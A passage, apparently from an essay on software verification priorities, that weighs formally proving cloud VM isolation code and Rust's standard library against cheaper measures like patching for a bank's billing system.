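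The code that separates customers' virtual machines in a cloud data centre fits this description. Firecracker, one such program, is already written in Rust, so a proof would be worth paying for mainly if it ruled out logic errors that let one customer read another's data. Galois names similar targets, including access control and the boundaries around cryptographic keys.

Rust's own standard library may be an even better candidate. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, November 2026) reports that Microsoft researchers used AI tools to find memory errors in the library, some of which entirely safe Rust code could trigger. Nearly every program translated into Rust depends on this library, and most contain their own compiled copy, so their owners have to rebuild and reinstall them to get a fix. The main specification is Rust's existing guarantee that safe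 code never causes undefined behaviour, so nobody needs to interview retired programmers to work it out. Kan and colleagues' system has already proved lemmas about the library's safety.

A bank's billing system is large, changes with the law and serves one owner, who may not know all the rules the system follows. Unless a failure could cost the bank hundreds of millions of dollars, the bank would probably prevent more harm by spending the money on patching, login security and writing new code in a safer language than by verifying or rewriting the system.
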